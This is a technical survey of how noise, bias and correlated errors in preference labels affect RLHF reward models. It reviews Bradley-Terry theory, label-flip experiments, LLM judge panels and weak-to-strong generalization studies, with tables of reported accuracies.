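Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when pairs are sampled evenly and each response has its own score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is the same property that preserved the order under random flips. Up to a change of scale, this average is the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every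 other head-to-head, and A is such an option here.

If the reference is the majority preference on each pair, the model orders A and B wrongly. But ranking B first is also reasonable, since no rater puts it last and 40 percent put A last. The two rankings depend on different definitions of what a divided group wants, and collecting more labels from the group can't show which definition a developer should use.

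Either A or B could have the higher average value to raters. If the larger group values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. If the larger group's values are 1, 0.1 and 0 and the smaller group's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. Both cases produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

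The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on all users' labels makes it leave the grants out. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need the money.

The Borda count has two further weaknesses. Its result can depend on responses that are nobody's first choice. If raters never saw C, A would come first with 60 percent of the labels. Raters can also gain by labelling dishonestly. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall to 40 percent and A would come first with 60 percent.

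The theorem applies less exactly to a real reward model, which shares parameters among responses and is rarely trained on every pair equally often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of responses, and it changes as developers collect more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar compromise in an experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data. Some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the reward model's input did not include which question a label answered. The researchers tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher on 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 52.4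 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. This result could occur even if every rater answered their own question correctly every time.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

The last failure concerns how much information a group of raters provides. Let each rater's error on a pair be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors. The average error of k raters then has a variance of

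v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

where v is the variance for one rater. Independent raters would give v/k. The k correlated raters are therefore worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. At ρ = 0.1, 100 raters are worth about 9, and 1,000 are worth just under 10. No number of raters can be worth more than 1/ρ.

Recruiting from more sources helps if each source has its own errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, which makes them equivalent to 48 independent raters. By the same formula, 1,000 raters in groups of 20 would be equivalent to about 345. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them directly for the raters who produce preference labels.

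The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models acting as judges, which developers also use to produce preference labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 response pairs with known answers. The average error correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5 percent for independent judges of the same quality.

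Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they seem. On a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, Kohli found that unanimous votes contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1 percent of the time. If the judges had erred independently, this would have happened about 0.02 percent of the time. Differences in difficulty between items can make errors coincide even when judges share no bias, but they explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on this task. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped.

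Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on such tasks. But he drew their labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, so the estimate can't show whether particular annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

The effective number of judges describes how precise their average is, but it does not predict how often their majority vote is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3 percent of pairs. A panel of eleven models of mixed strength was worth 3.8 independent judges but was right on only 91.5 percent, because the three leading models made fewer errors individually.

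### What the labels can reveal

A bias b shared by all raters cannot be detected from the labels alone, because unbiased raters would give the same labels if the true reward were r + b. A flip rate above one half is just as hard to detect when it affects a whole kind of pair. Detecting either requires other evidence, such as questions with known answers or labels from a second group of raters who lack the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest one such comparison, between raters who wrote the prompt and raters who did not. They conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they may share the misconception in it.

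Changing only the length of a response would show whether raters prefer longer responses, but not whether they are wrong to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. It also cites work in which two methods of removing the link between length and reward made reward models less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer response, so some of what looks like bias was evidently a real preference.

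Differences between raters are easier to detect, provided each pair has many labels. In the example with A, B and C, the labels would then show a poor fit, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores can match 60, 60 and 100 percent. But uneven flip rates can also cause a poor fit, and with one label per pair neither problem is directly visible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detect hidden context by training a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. On Anthropic's data, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. The model was trained without information about which question each rater had answered.

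A wide spread does not show why raters disagree. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if they all tossed coins. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise labels are not enough. In this example, rankings would show B always in the middle. Asking the same raters again would also help, because people with settled views would repeat their answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that anonymous two-way labels cannot distinguish a real preference from a forced choice by someone who had none, and that a better estimation method cannot fix this.

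Error correlation requires an outside reference as well. If all raters have accuracy q against that reference and any two agree at rate a, then

ρ = 1 − (1 − a)/(2q(1 − q))

If two raters agree 70 percent of the time, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero if their labels are 81.6 percent accurate and 0.2 if they are 75 percent accurate. 100 raters are equivalent to 100 independent raters in the first case, but only about 5 in the second.

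The reference can be small and imperfect. Hossain and colleagues estimated the correlation among ten judges from 1,133 trusted pairs, and randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the trusted labels moved the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.23. Random mistakes in a reference are tolerable for this purpose, but if the people who wrote it had the same bias as the raters, the errors they shared would count as correct answers.

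## Experiments that flip labels at random

Random error is the easiest kind to test. Researchers take an existing preference dataset, swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs, and train a reward model on the altered data. If random errors cancel out, accuracy should fall slowly at first and reach chance only when half the pairs are flipped. Most published results follow this pattern, but the usual way of reporting them overstates how robust reward models are.

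### Thirty percent flips in four datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, which range from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For each dataset, they started from OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and the chat version of that Llama 2 model. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs when 30 percent of the training labels were flipped, as a percentage of peak accuracy.

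| Starting model | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Thirteen of the sixteen models kept more than 90 percent of their accuracy. Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Scores on ordinary chat and safety held up until about 40 percent of the labels were flipped. On harder chat and reasoning, most of the models scored too poorly even with the original labels to show an effect from flipping them.

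As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards one half, usually without crossing it. This matches the theory, in which random flips shrink reward gaps but rarely reverse them.

Flipping labels can even make a reward model's predictions better calibrated. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. The original model was probably overconfident on the benchmark, and the flips corrected some of that.

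Predicted probabilities moved towards one half fastest for the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. The Chatbot Arena models still kept most of their accuracy, so a quick loss of confidence does not predict a large loss of accuracy. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have been noisier to begin with. But Anthropic's dataset also contains many pairs of very similar responses, whose small reward gaps would produce uncertain predictions even if annotators had labelled them carefully.

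### How much accuracy is left above chance

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant". That overstates the result, because a model that guesses still gets half the pairs right. If a model starts at 75 percent accuracy and ends up guessing, it has "kept" 67 percent of its accuracy and learned nothing. A better measure is the share of its margin over chance that it keeps:

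margin kept = (accuracy after flipping − 50)/(accuracy before flipping − 50)

A model that starts at 75 percent accuracy and keeps 95 percent of it falls to 71.25 percent, which is 85 percent of its original margin over the 50 percent expected by chance. If it keeps only 78.9 percent of its accuracy, it falls to 59.2 percent and keeps 37 percent of the margin. These figures depend on an assumed starting accuracy because Shen and colleagues' table gives only the ratios. From a start of 68 percent, which is typical for Anthropic's data, keeping 78.9 percent of accuracy would leave 20 percent of the margin.

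The margin measure also removes a distortion caused by noisy test labels. Suppose flips in the training data lower a model's true accuracy from 95 to 80 percent. If 20 percent of the test labels are also flipped at random, its measured accuracy falls from 77 to 68 percent. The model keeps 88 percent of its measured accuracy but only 84 percent of its true accuracy, so the noisy test makes it look more robust. It keeps 67 percent of its margin over 50 percent accuracy in both cases.

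To tell whether errors are cancelling, we need to know how much margin a model would keep if they were not. A model that judges each new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair would provide this baseline, because each judgment would use only one label. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random would multiply its margin by 1 − 2ε, just as it multiplies the majority's lead in the labels. At 30 percent flips, the model would keep 40 percent of its margin. A model that keeps more is combining information from several labels.

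A model that starts at 75 percent accuracy and keeps 40 percent of its margin over chance falls to 60 percent, which is 80 percent of its starting accuracy. Fifteen of the sixteen models kept more than that. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Anthropic's data. On UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, models that started at 75 percent would have kept between 77 and 86 percent of their margin. This is good evidence that errors cancel, although the models did lose some accuracy.

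The flips also did more harm than the sample-size theory predicts. For evenly matched pairs, a flip rate of 30 percent should leave each label with 16 percent as much information as an unflipped one. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues found that training on 10 to 25 percent of Anthropic's dataset gave more than 95 percent of the accuracy of training on all of it. Flipping 30 percent of the labels should therefore have reduced accuracy by about 5 percent, but it reduced it by between 7 and 21 percent. One reason may be that flips remove more information from lopsided pairs than from even ones. Another may be that models fit some of the flipped labels individually.

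### Accuracy at 20 and 40 percent flips

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) report actual accuracies in *Two Minds Better Than One*, so the margin can be calculated without assuming a starting point. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, a dataset whose builders selected pairs strictly for quality. They flipped 20 or 40 percent of the training labels at random. The last row shows the margin that a model copying single labels would keep.

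| Training data and test | Accuracy at 0% | At 20% | At 40% | Margin kept at 20% | Margin kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, held-out pairs | 68.05 | 66.47 | 59.99 | 91% | 55% |
| Anthropic, RewardBench | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 | 95% | 87% |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 72.60 | 67.26 | 62.60 | 76% | 56% |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 71.76 | 70.19 | 66.53 | 93% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.85 | 69.41 | 60.60 | 57% | 31% |
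| Copying single labels | | | | 60% | 20% |

At 40 percent flips, every model kept more of its margin than copying would allow. At 20 percent, all but the Skywork-Reward model did.

The measured effect of flipping labels depends on the test. With 40 percent of its training labels flipped, the reward model trained on Anthropic's data lost two points of accuracy on RewardBench and eight on held-out pairs. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic's held-out pairs include more close calls, where a small error in the learned scores can reverse the order. Random errors in the held-out labels can't explain the difference, because they would shrink the model's margin over chance by the same proportion whether or not its training labels were flipped.

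The Skywork-Reward model had the highest accuracy with the original labels and lost the most accuracy as labels were flipped. At 20 percent flips it had fallen slightly below the UltraFeedback model on the same benchmark, and at 40 percent it was below both other models. Shen and colleagues had suggested that better datasets tolerate more noise, and had found no case where a weaker dataset overtook a stronger one as flips increased. The results of Zhang and colleagues contradict both.

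Skywork-Reward's advantage may come from a small number of pairs that closely resemble the benchmark. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) marks published Skywork reward models as possibly contaminated with RewardBench data. If only a few labels teach a distinction that the benchmark measures, their errors are less likely to cancel out. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the corrected loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had proposed, which in theory removes the effect of random flips. At 20 percent flips, it was more accurate than the ordinary loss in four of the five comparisons in the table, but at 40 percent it was more accurate in only two. At 40 percent, the correction gives the recorded label a weight of 3 and the opposite label a weight of −2, which amplifies chance differences between labels when the dataset is finite. Khetan and colleagues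 had warned about this instability.

### Ratings redrawn at random

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests a kind of corruption that is milder, though it looks more severe. In its training data, HelpSteer2, each pair has one of seven ratings, ranging from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that learns both the reward scores and the boundaries between the ratings. They corrupted a label by replacing it with a rating drawn at random from all seven.

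If the original rating favoured response A, three of the seven possible redrawn ratings still favour A, three favour B and one is a tie. When the researchers redrew 25 percent of the labels, about 11 percent of those with a preference switched to the other response, and another 4 percent became ties. Redrawn ratings favour neither response on average, so redrawing 25 percent of labels reduces the majority's lead by 25 percent, the same reduction as flipping 12.5 percent of them.

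| Labels redrawn | Equivalent flip rate | Lead left in the labels | RewardBench accuracy | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 84.3 | 100% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 75% | 80.4 | 89% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75.7 | 75% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 72.2 | 65% |
| All | 50% | 0% | 53.2 | 9% |

The margin fell much more slowly than the lead in the labels, as expected if errors cancel out. With three quarters of its ratings redrawn, the model still had about two thirds of its margin. At 25 percent corruption, accuracy went from 65.4 to 65.5 percent on RM-Bench but fell by almost four points on RewardBench. The paper describes performance at this level as matching the clean baseline, which is true only of the RM-Bench result.

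Single results from these runs are uncertain by a few points, and scores for individual categories by more. The model trained entirely on random ratings got 66.8 percent of the reasoning pairs right, while the model trained with half the ratings redrawn got 61.9 percent. In the other categories, the model trained entirely on random ratings scored between 44 and 54 percent. If the better answers in a category share a surface feature, such as length, a model that happens to favour that feature can score well above chance without having learned anything about quality.

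The paper also tests "systematic shift noise", meant to represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent even when every label was shifted. But each rating moved one step up or down with equal probability, so the shifts had no consistent direction. They also never reversed a preference, because a weak preference for A could become a tie or a stronger preference for A, but not a preference for B. The experiment shows that the model stays accurate when ratings of preference strength are imprecise. To test whether directional bias does harm, researchers would have to make the errors depend on a feature of the responses and compare the result with an equal number of random flips.

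### When half the labels are flipped

Jian and colleagues randomly flipped up to 50 percent of the labels in public preference pairs covering chat, mathematics and code, then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on them, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. The pairs were harder than usual because much of the data had been filtered to keep pairs that another language model often judged wrongly. The best RewardBench accuracy reached during training declined steadily at flip rates of 10 and 20 percent, and fell to chance at 50 percent.

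They conclude that ordinary reward models are "highly vulnerable" to corrupted labels, but the result at 50 percent does not support this. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which response is better, so no method could learn the order from them. Image classifiers can tolerate much more corruption because they choose among many categories. With ten categories, redrawing 80 percent of the labels at random leaves the right category with 28 percent of the labels and each wrong one with 8 percent. A preference label has only two values, so flipping 50 percent of the labels makes the right and wrong answers equally common.

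When 50 percent of the labels were flipped, the performance of PaTaRM, Jian and colleagues' method, dropped at first and then partly recovered. PaTaRM writes an evaluation of each response before scoring it, and it goes through supervised training before it learns from preferences. The recovery must have come from knowledge the model already had, and Jian and colleagues partly credit the supervised training. PaTaRM also reached a slightly higher peak with 10 to 20 percent of labels flipped than with none. Jian and colleagues suggest that a few wrong labels discourage the model from relying on superficial clues, but the experiment does not test this.

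A third kind of model, which reads both responses together and writes a verdict, shows more clearly how random errors affect learning. The table lists its RewardBench accuracy during training.

| Flip rate | Before training | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.41 | 83.39 | 86.15 | 86.74 | 87.16 | 86.54 |
| 20% | 81.41 | 82.45 | 84.03 | 85.96 | 86.63 | 87.23 |
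| 50% | 81.41 | 53.02 | 51.73 | 50.55 | 49.89 | 49.86 |

With 20 percent flips, the model learned more slowly but ended at about the same accuracy, as the theory of random errors predicts. With 50 percent flips, the model learned nothing from the labels, and within 32 steps training had erased most of what it had learned before.

### Simulated raters who err on close pairs

Sun and colleagues tested errors that depend on the reward gap between the two responses, instead of uniform flips. Their simulated raters choose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true reward gap and β is the rater's ability. A rater with β = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. In one of their worked examples, about 67.5 percent of the labels are correct. Two such raters would agree on about 59 percent of pairs, slightly below the usual range for people.

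Human errors that depend on the reward gap fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because lowering β shrinks every gap by the same proportion. Uniform flips shrink the gaps unevenly, which can change a ranking. If 22 percent of labels are wrong and the errors depend on the gap, raters mislabel 45 percent of pairs with a βΔ of 0.2 but only 2 percent of those with a βΔ of 4. Uniform flips would reverse 22 percent of the labels in both groups. Adding uniform flips to a dataset is therefore a harsher test than adding the same number of ordinary human errors.

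Sun and colleagues ran 12,960 configurations, combining six levels of rater ability, six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, three types of reward model, four levels of label availability and five random seeds. They used the runs mainly to compare Bradley-Terry training with ordinary classifiers. Their reward models were small and scored fixed representations of the text, so the results apply less directly to developers who retrain a whole language model.

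Their theory also suggests that the same raters would label more of the pairs correctly if they compared responses to different prompts, because the reward gaps would be larger on average. The proof assumes that the rewards for each prompt have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that a rater's accuracy rises with the gap, but by less and less as the gap grows.

### Memorized flips

A reward model that makes several passes through the data may memorize flipped labels instead of letting the labels on similar pairs outweigh them.

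Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual pairs over repeated passes through Anthropic's original data. On most pairs, the loss was low and steady. On others, it stayed high and the model kept predicting the opposite of the recorded label. These pairs were either mislabelled or unusually hard. On the rest, the loss fluctuated and the predictions were close to random. The researchers read some of these pairs and found many in which people would struggle to tell the two responses apart. The model therefore did not fit many of the doubtful labels, presumably because labels on similar pairs moved its scores in the opposite direction.

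Resistance to the flipped labels was incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback, the gap in loss between flipped and unflipped pairs was smaller for an ordinary reward model than for one trained with their filtering method, probably because the ordinary model had fitted more of the flips.

One filtering method trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it rates most plausible, and the other model trains only on those. Both models also see the easier pairs first. With 40 percent of labels flipped, filtering raised the accuracy of the Skywork-Reward model from 60.6 to 69.4 percent, but on held-out Anthropic pairs it raised accuracy only from 60.0 to 61.1 percent. Results were worse when a single model selected its own training pairs. Memorization would cause this, since a model that has memorized a flipped label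 will rate that label plausible. The method needs an estimate of the flip rate to determine how many pairs to discard.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* found little memorization of random labels. As the researchers replaced more ratings with random ones, the model fitted its training labels less well. When all the ratings were random, five passes through about 8,700 pairs barely improved the fit. But with the original labels, a model of the same type predicted the exact rating for 60.2 percent of training pairs and only 29.7 percent of test pairs, so it had evidently learned some details of the training set that did not carry over to new pairs.

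The number of training passes therefore matters when comparing flip experiments. Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM on its preference pairs for a single pass, which gave it little opportunity to memorize individual labels. For their Bradley-Terry baseline, they report the best accuracy reached at any point, so that figure would not show a later decline caused by memorization.

### Noise and knowledge already present

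A stated flip rate counts only the errors that the experimenters added. If 18.4 percent of the original labels already depart from the majority at random, flipping another 30 percent brings the total to 37.4 percent, because some flips correct existing errors. A developer would then need about 16 times as many labels as with perfectly clean data. But existing noise also lowers the baseline model's accuracy, which leaves it less margin to lose. This may be why the model trained on Anthropic's data lost a smaller share of its margin than the one trained on Skywork-Reward.

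Model size has no clear effect. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the two smaller models on all four datasets. Larger models may memorize more, but the smaller ones probably also started from lower accuracy, which makes the percentages hard to compare. For example, a model that starts at 62 percent accuracy and drops to 50 percent, the level of guessing, still keeps 81 percent of its accuracy.

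A model's earlier training can matter more. On Anthropic's data, the chat version of Llama 2 kept 92.7 percent of its accuracy, compared with 78.9 percent for the base version of the same size. But Meta had already trained the chat version on human feedback that included part of this dataset with its original, unflipped labels. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn the right order from the flipped labels alone.

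The results of Jian and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their model that compares two responses scored 81.4 percent on RewardBench before training on any of their preference labels, and 86.5 percent after training on the unflipped ones. If training on flipped labels had left its accuracy unchanged, it would still have had 94 percent of the accuracy it reached with unflipped labels. A flip experiment that starts from a capable language model therefore needs to report accuracy before training too, so that readers can see how much the model learned from the labels.

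## Experiments that give the same number of errors a pattern

Flipping labels at random cannot show whether the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied which labels were wrong.

### How much of the gap a student recovers

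Burns and colleagues trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find the student's ceiling, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy measured against the correct answers. In one test, a weak image classifier was 56.6 percent accurate. A stronger vision model reached 64.2 percent when trained on the classifier's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.42. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor exactly, and 1 if it matched the model trained on correct labels.

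On 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification, students almost always outperformed their supervisors, and the largest students often had a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.5. The supervisors were small models, which tend to fail on particular kinds of question, so the students had overcome at least some patterned errors.

### Six patterns at one error rate

To isolate the effect of the pattern, Burns and colleagues started from correct answers and reversed just enough labels to match a weak model's accuracy. In one version they reversed labels at random. In four others they reversed the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions the ceiling model was least confident about, or the questions it got right with the most confidence. The sixth version used the weak model's own labels.

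All six sets of labels were equally accurate, but the students' results varied widely. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With the weak model's own errors, accuracy often improved at first and then declined as the student learned to copy them. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner.

The theory of content-dependent flip rates explains the difference. Random errors leave most labels right on every kind of question, but when the errors all fall on the longest prompts, every label in that group is wrong. If that group is a fifth of the data, a student can fit all the labels by answering the shorter prompts correctly and reversing the correct answer on the longest ones, which leaves it 80 percent accurate with a PGR of 0.

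A simpler experiment separates the two effects more cleanly. The researchers took the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers to act as supervisors, using only some of the features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000. The student, a linear classifier trained on those labels, had access to all the features, so it could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. It was barely more accurate than its supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. When the researchers instead trained it on randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

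Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by stating the supervisor's answer in every prompt and then asking for the student's opinion. The average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students could still have used their knowledge of the questions, but repeating the stated answer fitted the training labels perfectly.

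The confidence loss also failed here. It adds a term to training that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the original tasks it had raised the average PGR to about 0.8, but with the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the PGR was only 0.046 ± 0.108.

### When a student cannot fit its teacher's mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student trained to match its teacher can still outperform it. Their teacher is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the explanation doesn't depend on randomness in the labels. In their account, the student corrects the teacher's mistakes when copying them would force it to make other mistakes on examples the teacher labelled correctly.

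Two conditions produce this result. The student must be robust, which means that it usually gives similar inputs the same label. The data must also have a property called expansion, which means that the wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Formally, a set of wrong examples B expands into a set of right examples A with factor c if, for every sufficiently large subset U of B,

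share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that U contains

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20 percent of examples and c is 1. A student that copies half of those mistakes agrees with the teacher on another 10 percent of the data. But the neighbours of the copied mistakes make up more than half of the correctly labelled examples, or over 40 percent of the data. A perfectly robust student would have to get all of those neighbours wrong too, so it matches the teacher's labels better by not copying the mistakes.

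This explanation fits random errors well, because they are scattered among correct labels. It does not fit errors on the longest prompts, because the nearest neighbours of a very long prompt may also be long and have wrong labels. The student can then copy the whole group of errors with almost no difficulty.

The student's representation of the text determines which examples count as neighbours. Lang and colleagues consider a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the teacher, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on those two words. A linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, does better than the teacher because a review with a sarcastic "incredible" sits near other complaints.

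### Reward models trained by weaker reward models

The experiments on the six error patterns and the readable-label test mostly used classification tasks. Burns and colleagues also ran their basic experiment on OpenAI's data for ChatGPT reward models, and the results were much worse. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

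Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low figure, because they shrink the top and bottom of the PGR fraction by the same proportion. Shared rater biases might explain part of it. The ceiling model was trained on human labels and could have learned those biases, which would raise its score on a test that also uses human labels.

Later results on public preference data are better but uneven. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on half of each dataset, used them to relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on those new labels. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for the three helpfulness datasets. The ceiling is the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the datasets' own labels.

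| Models and dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 0.32 |
| Llama, Anthropic helpfulness | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0.99 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 | −0.88 |
| Qwen, Anthropic helpfulness | 71.1 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 1.73 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | −0.89 |

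The PGR values vary so widely because the ceilings are at most 5.3 points above the teachers. Counting wins is more informative. With three harmlessness datasets included, the student beat its teacher in nine of twelve cases, so reward models can correct some of a weaker model's errors. The confidence loss, which had worked so well in classification, left the students slightly further from their ceilings on average.

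Le and colleagues also tested each student on datasets it had not trained on. A Llama student that learned HelpSteer3 preferences from its teacher was right on 54.4 percent of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The same model reached 61.0 percent when trained on HelpSteer3's own labels and 72.6 percent when trained on Anthropic's. On average, students scored 6.4 points below models trained on the target dataset. Models trained on the original labels of the student's training dataset still scored 5.2 points below, so the teacher's errors accounted for only about 1.2 points of the gap.

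Reward models therefore learn much that applies only to the dataset they were trained on. Some of this could be rater bias, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, writing styles and labelling instructions, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

### Errors on close pairs and on clear ones

Simulated robots allow a more controlled test on preferences because a program can compute which of two movements is really better. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped 10 to 40 percent of the preference labels, either uniformly or according to features of the pair. They trained a reward model and a policy with RIME, an algorithm that filters out labels it classifies as wrong. The table gives the average final return (total true reward, so higher is better) for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

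| Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly on pairs of similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On pairs with the smallest predicted reward gap | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that score high on a mix of both | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

These results don't necessarily contradict the theory that errors on close pairs are the least harmful, because the errors in the third row are much more severe than ordinary gap-dependent ones. Ordinary gap-dependent errors still leave most labels on a close pair right. Li and colleagues reversed every label on the closest pairs, and they reselected those pairs as the reward model changed.

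The effect of patterned errors depends on the task. Across eight patterns and four flip rates, patterned errors led to lower average returns than uniform ones in 30 of 32 comparisons for HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 for a four-legged robot, but only 11 of 32 for a two-legged walker. The paper emphasizes the results at a 10 percent flip rate, where patterned errors were worse in 20 of 24 comparisons, but at 20 percent they were worse in only 11. Each average comes from five runs that often differed by more than 100 points, so many comparisons could have gone the other way.

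Patterned errors can also do far less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the rater in CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole. The model got 45.8 percent of the labels wrong, but the policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate (values closer to zero are better). Uniform flips at that rate raise the number of labels needed about 140-fold, whereas the small model's errors fell mostly on pairs of nearly identical images and left most of the clear comparisons correctly labelled. Labels from a larger model, which got 7 percent of pairs wrong, led to a worse return than uniform errors did (−158 compared with −22), though this comparison rests on a single run.

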